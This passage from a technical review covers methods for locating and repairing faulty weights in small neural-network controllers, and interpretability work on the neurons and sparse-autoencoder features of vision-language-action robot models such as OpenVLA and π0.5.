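| Cruise control, larger | 450 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Fuel supply | 675 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Steam condenser | 675 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Steam condenser with memory | 18 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
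| Water tank | 50 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

Some false discoveries are unavoidable, because a shortlist of 90 weights can contain at most five planted faults. In the larger cruise controller, however, about 97% of the weights on SpectAcle's shortlist were healthy, which is hardly better than a random shortlist. For that network's other specification, a simpler method that counted every weight with any impact as active scored 0.27 for detection, while no version of SpectAcle scored above 0.22.

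The way the researchers planted the faults may also have made them easier to find. They tried up to 20 new values for each weight of the larger cruise controller, but for the first specification only 39 of the 450 weights yielded a usable fault. The test therefore mostly involved weights with an unusually strong influence on the car. Forward impact measures influence, so SpectAcle might have ranked many of these weights highly even without comparing passing and failing runs. Ranking the weights by average forward impact alone would have tested this, but the researchers compared SpectAcle only with random choice and the simpler method.

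The weight counts also cover only the connections between hidden layers. If a cruise controller responds too weakly to the difference in speed because of the weights on its speed inputs, searching the hidden connections cannot find the original fault.

### Patterns of activity over time

Tactical, a related tool from Lyu and colleagues, ranks units instead of weights. It checks once per run whether a unit showed a certain pattern of activity before the violation. The researchers tried eight patterns. Some require high activation, either momentary or sustained, and others require the activation to rise or fall.

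Suppose a unit's activation rises sharply in 18 of 20 failing runs (a share of 0.9) and in 8 of 80 passing runs (0.1). The Tarantula formula divides the failing share by the sum of both shares, so the unit's suspiciousness score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

Lyu and colleagues planted up to three faults per network to make 3,504 faulty versions, and used about a fifth of them to choose Tactical's settings. On the rest, average detection scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, compared with 0.10 for random choice. The best pattern overall was a rise in activation, which scored between 0.10 and 0.30.

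The 0.10 came from a steam condenser network with four layers of 15 units, the same size as the one on which SpectAcle did very well. Three different patterns gave exactly the same score there, probably because every unit showed these patterns in every run. All the units would then have the same counts, so the method could not rank them.

The best scoring formula also differed between the two studies. Tarantula was the best for Tactical and the worst for SpectAcle, although both studies used the same four kinds of system. An engineer with a new controller therefore has little basis for choosing a formula in advance.

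### Active during a failure or responsible for it?

A unit that scores 0.9 may be working correctly. For example, a unit that becomes active when the gap is closing fast and makes the car brake will be active before most violations, because a gap that falls below 10 metres has usually been closing. It will be less active in runs where the car ahead drives steadily. Ordinary programs have the same problem, since error-handling code runs mostly after something has gone wrong.

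Weighting the last steps more heavily can make this worse. In the earlier cruise-control example, four outputs of zero acceleration made a violation unavoidable. If the network then braked as hard as it could, the gap would fall below 10 metres about 2.7 seconds later, after 27 correct commands. The four harmful commands would make up 13 per cent of the evidence from this run if every step counted equally, but only about 2 per cent with SpectAcle's weighting. Most of the suspicion would fall on the weights that made the car brake.

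In the tests, the weighted version still did better in 62.9 per cent of comparisons and worse in 31.8 per cent. But a planted fault is present at every step of a run, so these tests cannot show whether SpectAcle would find harmful decisions that a controller makes early on.

Lyu and colleagues recognise that their method does not establish causes. To establish them, they would have to force a different command at one moment, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the violation still occurred. They consider this difficult and leave it for future work.

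In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) look for the cause of a failure among a network's decisions. They write the network's behaviour as a table of inputs and outputs, then search for a change to the table that would have made the system meet its requirement. In the cruise-control example, when the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, the search might replace "no acceleration" with "brake at 3 metres per second squared". This would identify the harmful decision, but not the weights that produced it.

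### Do successful repairs confirm the suspects?

Both fault-finding studies also tried to repair the suspicious weights, using a search program from *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The program creates controllers with different values for those weights, simulates the test runs with each, and combines the most successful into new candidates. After 50 rounds, it returns the controller that passes the most runs.

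Of twelve controllers repaired with SpectAcle's shortlists, eleven then passed every run. The other, a fuel controller with five planted faults, went from passing 53 per cent of runs to 82 per cent. However, the researchers looked at the lists from all the versions and settings of SpectAcle and used the shortest one that contained every planted fault. An engineer could not choose a list this way without already knowing where the faults were.

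The eighteen successful repairs described earlier, six of them on badly trained controllers, were made to units that Tactical had marked as suspicious, but they were not compared with repairs to randomly chosen units. Those might also have worked, because the repair program could adjust every weight leading into a unit (15 in most of these networks), which gave it a lot of freedom to compensate for a fault elsewhere. The program also chose its repairs by how many test runs they passed, and neither study reports how the repaired controllers did on new runs.

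An earlier test of the repair program shows that knowing where the faults are does not guarantee a repair. The researchers changed ten weights in each of four networks and gave the program either only those ten or those ten plus some healthy ones. The table shows the average share of runs passed.

| Controller | Before repair | Ten faulty weights | Two healthy weights added | Four healthy weights added |
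|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 450 weights | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise control, 1,800 weights | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel supply, 450 weights | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel supply, 675 weights | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

In two of the networks, the repair worked better when the program could also change four healthy weights. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the population size, which grew with the number of weights and allowed a wider search. This may fully explain the result, but the result still means that a successful repair is weak evidence that the repaired weights were at fault.

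The range of permitted values supports the same conclusion. The program could at most halve or double a weight and could not change its sign. If a planted fault had turned 0.8 into −0.3, the program could only try values between −0.6 and −0.15, so it could not undo the fault and had to compensate with other changes.

Some repairs also caused new failures. In the larger fuel controller, up to 36 per cent of previously passing runs failed after the repair. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) criticise existing repair methods because fixing a controller for some starting conditions can spoil its performance from others.

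The comparison with random units has been made for other kinds of network. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) compared repairs to the most suspicious units, the least suspicious units and a random selection in three tasks. Only repairs to the most suspicious units were consistently good. *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that other repair methods also improved when applied to the units its own method had identified. Location can therefore matter for repair, but nobody has shown this for the controllers above.

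### Finding the filters behind a classifier's mistakes

If the correct answer is known, the search can use gradients directly. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, calculate a saliency score for each filter of an image classifier, where a filter is the set of weights that produces one channel. They measure how sensitive the error L is to each weight θᵢ and average the result over the filter's n weights:

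s = (1/n) Σ |∂L/∂θᵢ|

Filters in early layers have high scores for almost every image. To find the ones that are unusually important for a particular mistake, the researchers subtract the filter's average score over many images, μ, and divide by its standard deviation, σ:

ŝ = (s − μ)/σ

If a filter usually scores 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a score of 0.03 on an image gives ŝ = 4. An early filter that scores 0.20 on the same image, but usually scores 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.05, gets only ŝ = 0.2.

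When Levin and colleagues switched off the 100 most salient filters for each misclassified image, the network's confidence in its wrong answer fell by up to 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most mistakes, but still only 12 per cent of the total.

Adjusting the filters worked better than removing them. When the researchers took one training step on a single misclassified image, changing only its 150 most salient filters (about 0.6 per cent of the total) corrected the image as often as changing the whole network did. It also corrected other images with similar saliency scores more often than changing random filters did. The salient filters therefore seem to be involved in a type of mistake that several images share.

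A large gradient still shows only that changing a filter would reduce the error. The filter may work correctly, and changing it could compensate for a fault elsewhere, as in the controller repairs.

The method could work on TaxiNet because the plane's true position is known for every simulated image. An engineer could look for filters with unusually high scores in images that contain the plane's shadow. For cruise control, the robustness score of the whole run could replace the error if the car model is differentiable.

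### When no weight stands out

A planted fault is a few bad weights in a network that otherwise works, and the repair program of Lyu and colleagues depends on real failures being like this. Poor training may instead leave every weight slightly wrong. A network that learned to copy its last command has no bad weights in this sense, because they all serve the task it learned. SpectAcle would still rank the weights, because some weight always has the highest score.

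The six badly trained controllers in the Tactical study are the best available test of real failures. Lyu and colleagues obtained them by training networks with different methods and sizes until one failed some of its runs. Before repair, the six passed between 53 and 89 per cent of their runs. At least four had the same layers as a network in the study that passed every run, so their architecture did not cause the failures. But two networks trained separately usually differ in almost all their weights, so comparing the good one with the bad one would not produce a short list of faulty weights. Lyu and colleagues could check Tactical's rankings against the faults they had planted, but they had no such check for these six.

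Even a complete list of differences would not show which weights are wrong. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer along with all their connections, many weights move but the network's output stays the same. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, therefore score a repair by how well the network performs, not by whether each weight returns to its original value.

In one study, researchers planted two or three faults in each of 42 public networks for tasks such as language and image classification, and asked AI agents to restore the networks' performance. The agents could read and edit weights but had no access to gradients, and they were limited to 25 minutes and 50 batches of test inputs. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80 per cent of the lost performance on average, while most of the 19 models recovered between 10 and 38 per cent.

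Most agents found the faults. When they failed, it was usually because they then undid a correct edit that had not yet improved the score. The benchmark is designed so that correcting any one fault recovers less than 20 per cent of the lost performance, which encourages this mistake. SpectAcle's planted faults were easier in this respect, because the researchers generally kept a combination only if it did more harm than the faults it combined. An engineer who tests suspicious weights in a real controller one at a time could wrongly rule out all of them if the failure depends on several together.

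The agents also had an advantage over engineers with a badly trained controller, because every planted fault could be reversed exactly by changing only a small share of the weights.

Changing weights may be the wrong remedy if the fault lies in the architecture or the training. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) treats changes to the training settings as a separate family of repairs. *ArchRepair Block Level Architecture Oriented Repairing for Deep Neural Networks* uses suspicion scores to choose a block of layers, then searches for a better architecture and better weights for that block. But changing a block would not help a cruise controller that never receives the speeds.

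### A suspicious weight has no label

Suppose SpectAcle gives its highest score to the weight between unit 7 of a cruise controller's second layer and unit 3 of its third. The engineer now knows which weight to inspect, but not whether it carries information about the gap, the closing speed or something without a name. Either unit may also be polysemantic, so the weight could matter for different reasons in different runs.

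Levin and colleagues show one way to link weights to concepts. Their classifier labelled a photograph of a great white shark as a killer whale, with 78 per cent confidence. They traced the ten most salient filters back to the image and found that the filters' scores depended mainly on a seal and a boat near the shark. Hiding the seal lowered the confidence in "killer whale" to 53 per cent. Hiding the boat as well lowered it to 24 per cent, and the network then correctly classified the image as a great white shark. When they pasted the same region into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, though only by 3.75 per cent on average.

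The researchers suggest that the network associates killer whales with a combination of sea animals and man-made structures. The edited photographs support this explanation, but they test the image regions rather than the ten filters, because hiding the seal and boat changes the input to every filter in the network.

An engineer could do something similar for the cruise controller by listing the sensor readings from the moments in failing runs when the suspicious weight was active. If the gap was closing at more than 5 metres per second in nearly all of these readings, closing speed would be a reasonable first guess at what the weight carries. But the gap would probably also have been small at those moments, so the engineer would again need runs in which gap size and closing speed vary separately.

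Another option is to describe the fault by the situations in which it occurs and leave the weights unexplained. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, a tool that calculates which states a system can reach and changes the controller's commands in regions where the tool cannot prove safety. For a cruise controller, such a region would be a range of gaps and speeds, which an engineer can read directly. An unsafe controller may need many of these changes, and the researchers have tried the tool only on systems with few variables.

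## Do these methods work on large robot models?

The cruise controllers that Lyu and colleagues repaired had at most 1,800 weights between their hidden layers. OpenVLA, a publicly available controller for robot arms, has 7 billion parameters, so nobody can inspect its units one by one. But unlike the small controllers, it has a vocabulary, because its developers built it from a language model. Researchers have tried to use that vocabulary to name its units.

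### How OpenVLA chooses an action

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model. It receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs the robot's next movement. Such models start as vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text. Developers then train them to imitate recorded robot movements.

The model cuts the image into patches and the instruction into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each patch and each token has its own list of 4,096 activations, which passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between the lists, and a feed-forward step processes each list separately. Both steps add their results to the lists instead of replacing them.

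The output consists of tokens too. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenVLA describes each action with seven tokens, each with one of 256 possible values. Six set the arm's movement and rotation, and the seventh sets the gripper. The robot makes this small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the model starts again.

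Another widely studied model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, has two networks. A vision-language "backbone" processes the image and the instruction. An "action expert" takes the backbone's activations as input and produces a series of future actions at once, as continuous numbers instead of tokens.

### Naming a neuron by the words it promotes

In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues name the neurons of the feed-forward steps without collecting any labelled examples. They write the result of a feed-forward step as

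FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its output vector, a list of weights that stays fixed after training. A neuron therefore always adds the same vector, only more or less strongly. That vector has the same length as the list from which the model computes its next token. Multiplying it by the model's output weights gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the words with the highest scores serve as the neuron's name.

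Suppose the lists have only two numbers and a neuron's output vector is (2, −1). The model's output weights are (1, 0) for "up", (−1, 0) for "down" and (0, 1) for "cup". The scores are 2, −2 and −1, which give "up" a probability of 94 per cent if the vocabulary has no other words. The engineer would label this neuron "up".

Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of π0, a forerunner of π0.5, and of the vision-language model it was built from. They looked for neurons for which at least 4 of the top 30 tokens shared a pattern. One neuron in the vision-language model, for example, promoted "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Other patterns were shallower, such as words formatted like variable names in code. Training on robot movements hardly changed the share of neurons with a pattern, although π0 no longer outputs words.

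That last fact also makes the names harder to interpret. A robot model that outputs only actions never outputs "up", so a neuron that promotes the word can raise the arm only if later layers respond to the neuron's output or if its output vector also happens to favour upward actions. The name also doesn't describe the images that activate the neuron, which the CoinRun researchers used to name theirs.

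### Steering a robot with named neurons

To find out whether the names predict anything about movement, Häon and colleagues fixed the activations of a group of neurons S at a value α and left the others alone:

fᵢ(x) = α if i is in S

Policy Dissection intervenes in the same way, but picks its units by their rhythm instead of by words.

The simulated tests used OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop jobs such as putting objects into baskets and drawers. The researchers compared groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons with groups of "slow" ones at several values of α, with ten runs per task. On average, the arm moved 27.73 per cent further per step with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The standardised difference ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting it was close to zero and apparently in the wrong direction. The comparison also does not show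 whether steering with either group changed the robot's speed relative to no steering.

The physical tests used a version of π0 on a UR5 robot arm. Häon and colleagues first trained it on 75 recordings of the arm lifting a toy penguin into a basket at various heights, and on 120 recordings of it moving a toy seal to a plate at various speeds. The instructions did not mention height or speed. In ten runs per condition, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering random neurons made little difference, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. Steering the "high" and "fast" neurons changed the robot's usual behaviour little. The researchers suggest that the model may already have represented its normal path as high and fast.

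In the speed test, the researchers computed the steered actions at each step but let the robot carry out only the unsteered one, so that they could compare all the conditions on the same images. The test therefore shows that steering shortened the next predicted movement, but not that the arm would have completed the task slowly, since a steered robot would have reached different positions and seen different images.

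Jin and colleagues had less success with the method. They used π0.5 on another robot, which had to approach either red or yellow chips. With the instruction fixed at "Approach the chips", they strengthened six directions associated with words for red or six associated with words for yellow, in ten runs each. Neither group consistently moved the arm towards its colour, and the results overlapped with those for random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The study shows that the words a neuron promotes do not reliably predict its effect, although it is not a strict replication because the model, the robot and the kind of concept all differed from the original study.

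### Adjusting the strength during the run

With a fixed α, the intervention is equally strong throughout a task. That may be harmless while the arm crosses an empty table but not while it lowers a mug into a microwave. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust α at every step in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They searched OpenVLA for neurons whose promoted words resembled "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward", removed those that also promoted unrelated words, and kept ten.

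Their first regulator uses standard feedback. If e is the difference between the target height or speed and the measured one, then

α = 4e + 0.5 × (sum of all errors so far) + (e − previous e)

with α limited to values between 0 and 20. If the first two errors are 2 and 1, the second α is 4 + 1.5 − 1 = 4.5. Their second regulator is a small network that sets the ten neurons separately. It learns by trial and error on each task, with rewards both for greater height or speed and for completing the task.

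Babu and colleagues tested both regulators on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. The table averages their results over the four groups.

| Steering | Height (m) | Success | Speed (cm/s) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 71.37% | 14.2 | 71.37% |
| Fixed at 5 | 0.79 | 70.75% | 14.4 | 71.63% |
| Fixed at 10 | 0.79 | 71.25% | 14.1 | 57.88% |
| Fixed at 20 | 0.76 | 27.37% | 12.3 | 1.8% |
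| Feedback | 0.79 | 71.00% | 14.3 | 72.50% |
| Learned regulator | 0.79 | 73.88% | 14.2 | 76.12% |

Strong fixed steering ruined the controller. With the learned regulator, the model succeeded slightly more often than it did without steering, but the arm moved no higher or faster. Babu and colleagues explain that the regulator weakens the steering when height or speed would endanger the task. Judging by these averages, it weakened the steering so much that almost none of the intended change remained. The regulator probably raised success because it had practised each task with a reward for completing it, which OpenVLA itself had not.

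On a second benchmark, BridgeData, steering did have the intended effect. The learned regulator raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and the success rate from 40 to 48.9 per cent. A fixed value of 20 gave a higher speed, 25.2 centimetres per second, but a success rate of only 14.9 per cent.

The choice of neurons may explain part of the weak result on LIBERO. The six words include opposites, so holding every chosen neuron at the same high value may push the arm up and down at once. None of the words is about speed. Babu and colleagues did not try the learned regulator with ten random neurons, a comparison that would have shown whether the promoted words mattered.

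### Why one image cannot reveal speed

Babu and colleagues argue that speed differs from height in a more basic way. A single image shows how high the arm is but not how fast it is moving. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) note in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* that OpenVLA bases each action on only the current image and the instruction. Its neurons therefore cannot compute the arm's actual speed.

A neuron can correlate with speed even if it responds to something else. If the arm usually moves quickly when no object is near and slowly just before it grasps something, a neuron that responds to empty space around the gripper will be active mostly when the arm is fast. If an engineer holds this neuron at a high value as the gripper reaches a cup, the model may behave as if the cup were not there, and the arm might move faster or miss the cup.

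OpenVLA can still influence speed. Each action is a small movement, and longer movements make the arm go faster. A neuron can therefore represent how far to move next, and changing it can change the speed. But the model cannot detect that the arm is moving too slowly and correct it. Babu and colleagues' feedback regulator could do this because it received the measured speed from outside the network. Their learned regulator received only the ten neurons' activations, its own previous settings and the progress of the run. Speed affected it only through the rewards in training.

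### Splitting activations into sparse features

The results may also have been mixed because the chosen neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several concepts. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Fixing its activation would affect how the network processes both.

The usual explanation is superposition. A layer may need to represent many more concepts than it has units, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space instead of a unit of its own. Two units, for example, can hold three concepts in the directions

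bowl = (1, 0)

stove = (−0.5, 0.87)

gripper closed = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. But if only the stove is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). Multiplying these by each concept's direction and summing gives −0.5 for the bowl, 1 for the stove and −0.5 for the gripper. Replacing negative values with zero leaves only the stove. If the bowl and the stove are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts score 0.5 instead of 1. So the arrangement works well only if few of the concepts are present at once.

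A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without being told what they are. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe a common version. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i, and W, b and c are learned weights and constants. Scaling each uᵢ to length 1, training minimises

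‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. For one layer of OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues replaced 4,096 activations with 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. These features left a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained.

Small reconstruction errors can make a robot model fail. Jin and colleagues trained an autoencoder that captured 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations of a middle layer of OpenVLA. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. They explain that small errors shift some of the seven action tokens to neighbouring values, and these errors build up over the run. Failed runs typically ended with actions close to zero. The arm then stayed still, so the next image was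 the same as the last, and the model kept producing almost no movement. In π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, the same replacement left success above 95 per cent in every layer they tested.

To edit a feature without these errors, Jin and colleagues keep the original activations and add only the difference that the edit makes:

new activations = x + decoder(edited f) − decoder(f)

### Comparing features across models

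Grant, Zhao and Wang made the broadest comparison so far in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, first published in March 2026. They trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models and ran over 420,000 robot episodes, almost all of them simulated. They matched features to 79 concepts of movement, objects and space by comparing each feature's activation in tasks that involve a concept, such as "basket", with its activation in other tasks.

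They then tested the features by switching them off one at a time. Depending on the model, this had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of combinations of concept and task, which suggests that several features carry the same information. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, however, switching off a feature lowered success by 50 percentage points or more in at least 40 per cent of combinations. The model GR00T N1.5 was similarly sensitive. In three other models, such large effects were rare in almost every layer.

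The models also differed in how an autoencoder should handle their tokens. π0.5, which processes 50 action tokens together, succeeded in 81 per cent of runs with an autoencoder that handled each token separately, but in 3 per cent with one that averaged them. In X-VLA, averaging raised success from 51 to 80 per cent. Part of this pattern depends on how the researchers put the autoencoder's output back into the network. When they added it to the original activations instead of replacing them, averaging no longer caused a collapse in OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers.

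Grant and colleagues also replaced whole sets of activations, because editing a single feature could not show whether a model was looking for an object or heading for a familiar place. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them into its action expert while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes, the actions resembled those of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, excluding steps that resembled both tasks about equally. The model completed the newly instructed task in only 2.6 per cent of episodes. In SmolVLA, a much smaller model, the actions resembled those of the recorded task only 52.1 per cent of the time.

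The researchers repeated the test on a real UR10e arm. They instructed it to put a plush toy in a bowl but inserted activations recorded while it stacked blocks, and it went for the blocks in all 26 runs. With the two tasks swapped, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. The arm went for the object from the other task in none of the 49 runs without inserted activations and in 1 of the 48 runs with random activations of the same size. When the researchers moved the object used in the recording by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm reached for its old position in all 50 runs.

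Grant and colleagues conclude that the model has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why such models often fail when someone moves an object slightly. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they inserted the activations into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the network has nearly finished computing the movement. By then, even a controller that always located the object would have turned its position into a movement, and replaying that movement would take the arm to the old position. Without inserted activations, the real arm went to the displaced object.

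In their tests of instructions, π0.5's success on one group of LIBERO tasks fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent when the instruction was blank, so it clearly used the words there. Yet when told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. A probe could distinguish the types of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy in all five models, so the difference between "do" and "do not" was probably available inside π0.5, but it did not stop the model from doing the task.

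### Features tied to events in a run

Most of a run is uneventful movement, so in a study published in May, Jin and colleagues looked for features that change at important moments. For each run, they first approximated the path of the robot's hand with straight lines, using the fewest points that kept the lines close to the path. These points tend to mark events such as reaching an object or letting it go. They then grouped similar events from different runs of the same task and kept the groups that occurred in at least half of the runs.

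They then scored how sharply each feature rose, fell or spiked within five steps of an event. A feature that switches on as the gripper closes gets a high score, while one that is equally active before and after gets zero. They tested the ranking by setting the top features to zero one at a time. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features and with features that were very active around events. The table shows average success rates.

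| Edited layer | No edit | Changes at events | Most active near events | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the features that changed at events mattered much more than the others, and three of the top five caused almost all of the damage. In π0.5, the ranking made no useful difference, because no single backbone feature mattered much and nearly every highly ranked feature in the action expert was essential, whichever ranking method the researchers used.

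Removing a feature can stop the robot even if the feature doesn't represent the event used to select it. When Jin and colleagues chose features using one task and removed them in another, success fell almost as much as when they used the same task for both. The features seem to be involved in movements that many tasks share. A vision-language model wrote short descriptions of the events, but the researchers say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

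Strengthening a feature gave a more specific result. In two simulated tasks that involved lifting a bowl, multiplying one feature of the action expert by 1.5 raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres, and doing the same to another raised it by 7.2. The robot completed all 50 trials. But the feature that added 6.1 centimetres came from the random selection, so the event ranking was not needed to find it. On a real robot, suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the arm further from the chips named in the instruction. The effects in earlier layers were noisier.

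### Features that predict a failed run

Rogers and colleagues asked in October whether OpenVLA's features can be used to predict that a run will fail. They ran the model 500 times on ten long LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6 per cent of the runs. For each moment of a run, they trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the features' average activations over the previous 40 steps.

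A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. The researchers restored saved states of the simulator and let OpenVLA continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment after which the success rate of these attempts never exceeded 10 per cent. Before that point, the classifier gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the original activations instead of features, the figure was 65 per cent, and the margins of error overlap.

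At a low alarm threshold, the classifier warned of 88 per cent of failures in time but also raised an alarm in 64 per cent of successful runs. At a high threshold, it raised an alarm in only 14 per cent of successful runs but warned of only 33 per cent of failures in time.

Some individual features were strongly associated with the outcome. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. These runs came from four tasks, and the feature was typically active when the arm had stopped close to the object it was supposed to move.

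Three other features had the same record of 29 failures in 30 runs, but all of those runs came from the task of putting two moka pots on the stove. OpenVLA fails that task 88 per cent of the time, so 30 random runs of it would include about 26 failures. With 2,048 features, a few would reach 29 by luck. A feature that only responded to moka pots could therefore appear to predict failure.

Rogers and colleagues did not change any of these features during a run, and they describe the features as markers of an outcome rather than causes. They took the features from OpenVLA's first layer and averaged them over the image patches, so the features may mostly describe what the camera sees. Feature 480 could be a result of the arm stalling, in which case switching it off would not make the arm move.

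### Features that explain a failed run

Ahmed and colleagues, whose study appeared in November, tried to explain failures as well as detect them. They listed concepts in advance, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "close the gripper next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature was active, and the name had to meet the same standard in new runs. Swann and colleagues had earlier classed at most a tenth of a robot model's features as general and the rest as memorised from particular scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute that result partly to averaging all the tokens of an image, and their own autoencoder treats each token separately.

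They tested the decision features by fixing one at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation in simulated runs of OpenVLA, on tasks held back from training the autoencoder. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent. Other features fixed in the same way, and random directions of the same size, raised it by at most 8 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence so far that a named feature in a large robot model affects the action its name describes.

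The same test on π0.5 moved the arm the wrong way. A feature that was active when the model was about to move in the positive x direction lowered the share of such steps from 36 to 6 per cent. Probes trained with labels pointed the wrong way too, so the autoencoder was not the cause. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose

movement = 2a − b

and b is normally equal to a. The movement then equals b, so b predicts it perfectly, but raising b alone makes the movement smaller. An engineer who relied on the feature's name would have steered the robot in the opposite direction.

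To detect failures, Ahmed and colleagues recorded how long each named feature stayed active and how often it switched on and off, then combined these into a score. An alarm based on this score caught 99 per cent of failures on π0.5 in simulation, with false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. An alarm based on all the activations caught 95 per cent with 6 per cent false alarms, though the two were about equally good at ranking runs. The score-based alarm usually came ten steps after the failure had begun, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the early warnings of Rogers and colleagues. On a real robot placing a pot and its lid on a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts.

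In the basic version, the score is a weighted sum, so the researchers can calculate how much each concept contributed to an alarm. A language model then turns the main contributions into a short explanation. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the "close the gripper" feature was active, but no feature for a grasped bowl ever activated. The generated explanation was that the robot model had closed the gripper too early.

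These explanations were often wrong about the type of failure. They matched the type in the simulator's record for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. On the real robot, they were correct for 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be checked. The usual mistake was to report that the robot had not placed the lid when it had never grasped it. This happened because features for holding the lid activated briefly in those attempts.

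Only the decision features passed an intervention test, and only in simulation. Ahmed and colleagues did not run this test on state features such as "bowl grasped", or try to prevent a failure by changing any feature. In the bowl example, an engineer could restart the run just before the alarm and hold the "close the gripper" feature at zero until the gripper reached the bowl. If the robot then picked up the bowl, and holding other features at zero did not help, it would be much more convincing that the early decision to close the gripper caused the failure.

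### Are single neurons clean enough to name?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that single neurons mix too many concepts, but in 2026 several of them challenged that belief. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable, and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of those in one openly available language model have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. A neuron that signals one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative would therefore count as clean.

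Anthropic, which had helped to popularise sparse autoencoders, reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The neuron for cats and cars could still respond to a cat in one image and a car in another. This result may be enough for an engineer who wants to know what a neuron is doing at one moment, but it is not enough for one who wants to hold its activation fixed for a whole run, because the neuron's contribution may change during the run.

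Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in January 2026 (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computations as an autoencoder's features. Roughly, an explanation that uses neurons need not involve more parts than one that uses those features, but this doesn't establish whether a person can name each part.

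All three studies examined language models, and the evidence from robots is less favourable to neurons. Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule gave no names to OpenVLA's feed-forward neurons but dozens to the autoencoder's features. In π0.5's action expert, however, neurons covered 6 to 8 concepts per task and features covered 7 to 10. Most of the concepts the neurons covered applied to every action token, and the features were better at separating decisions about particular steps.

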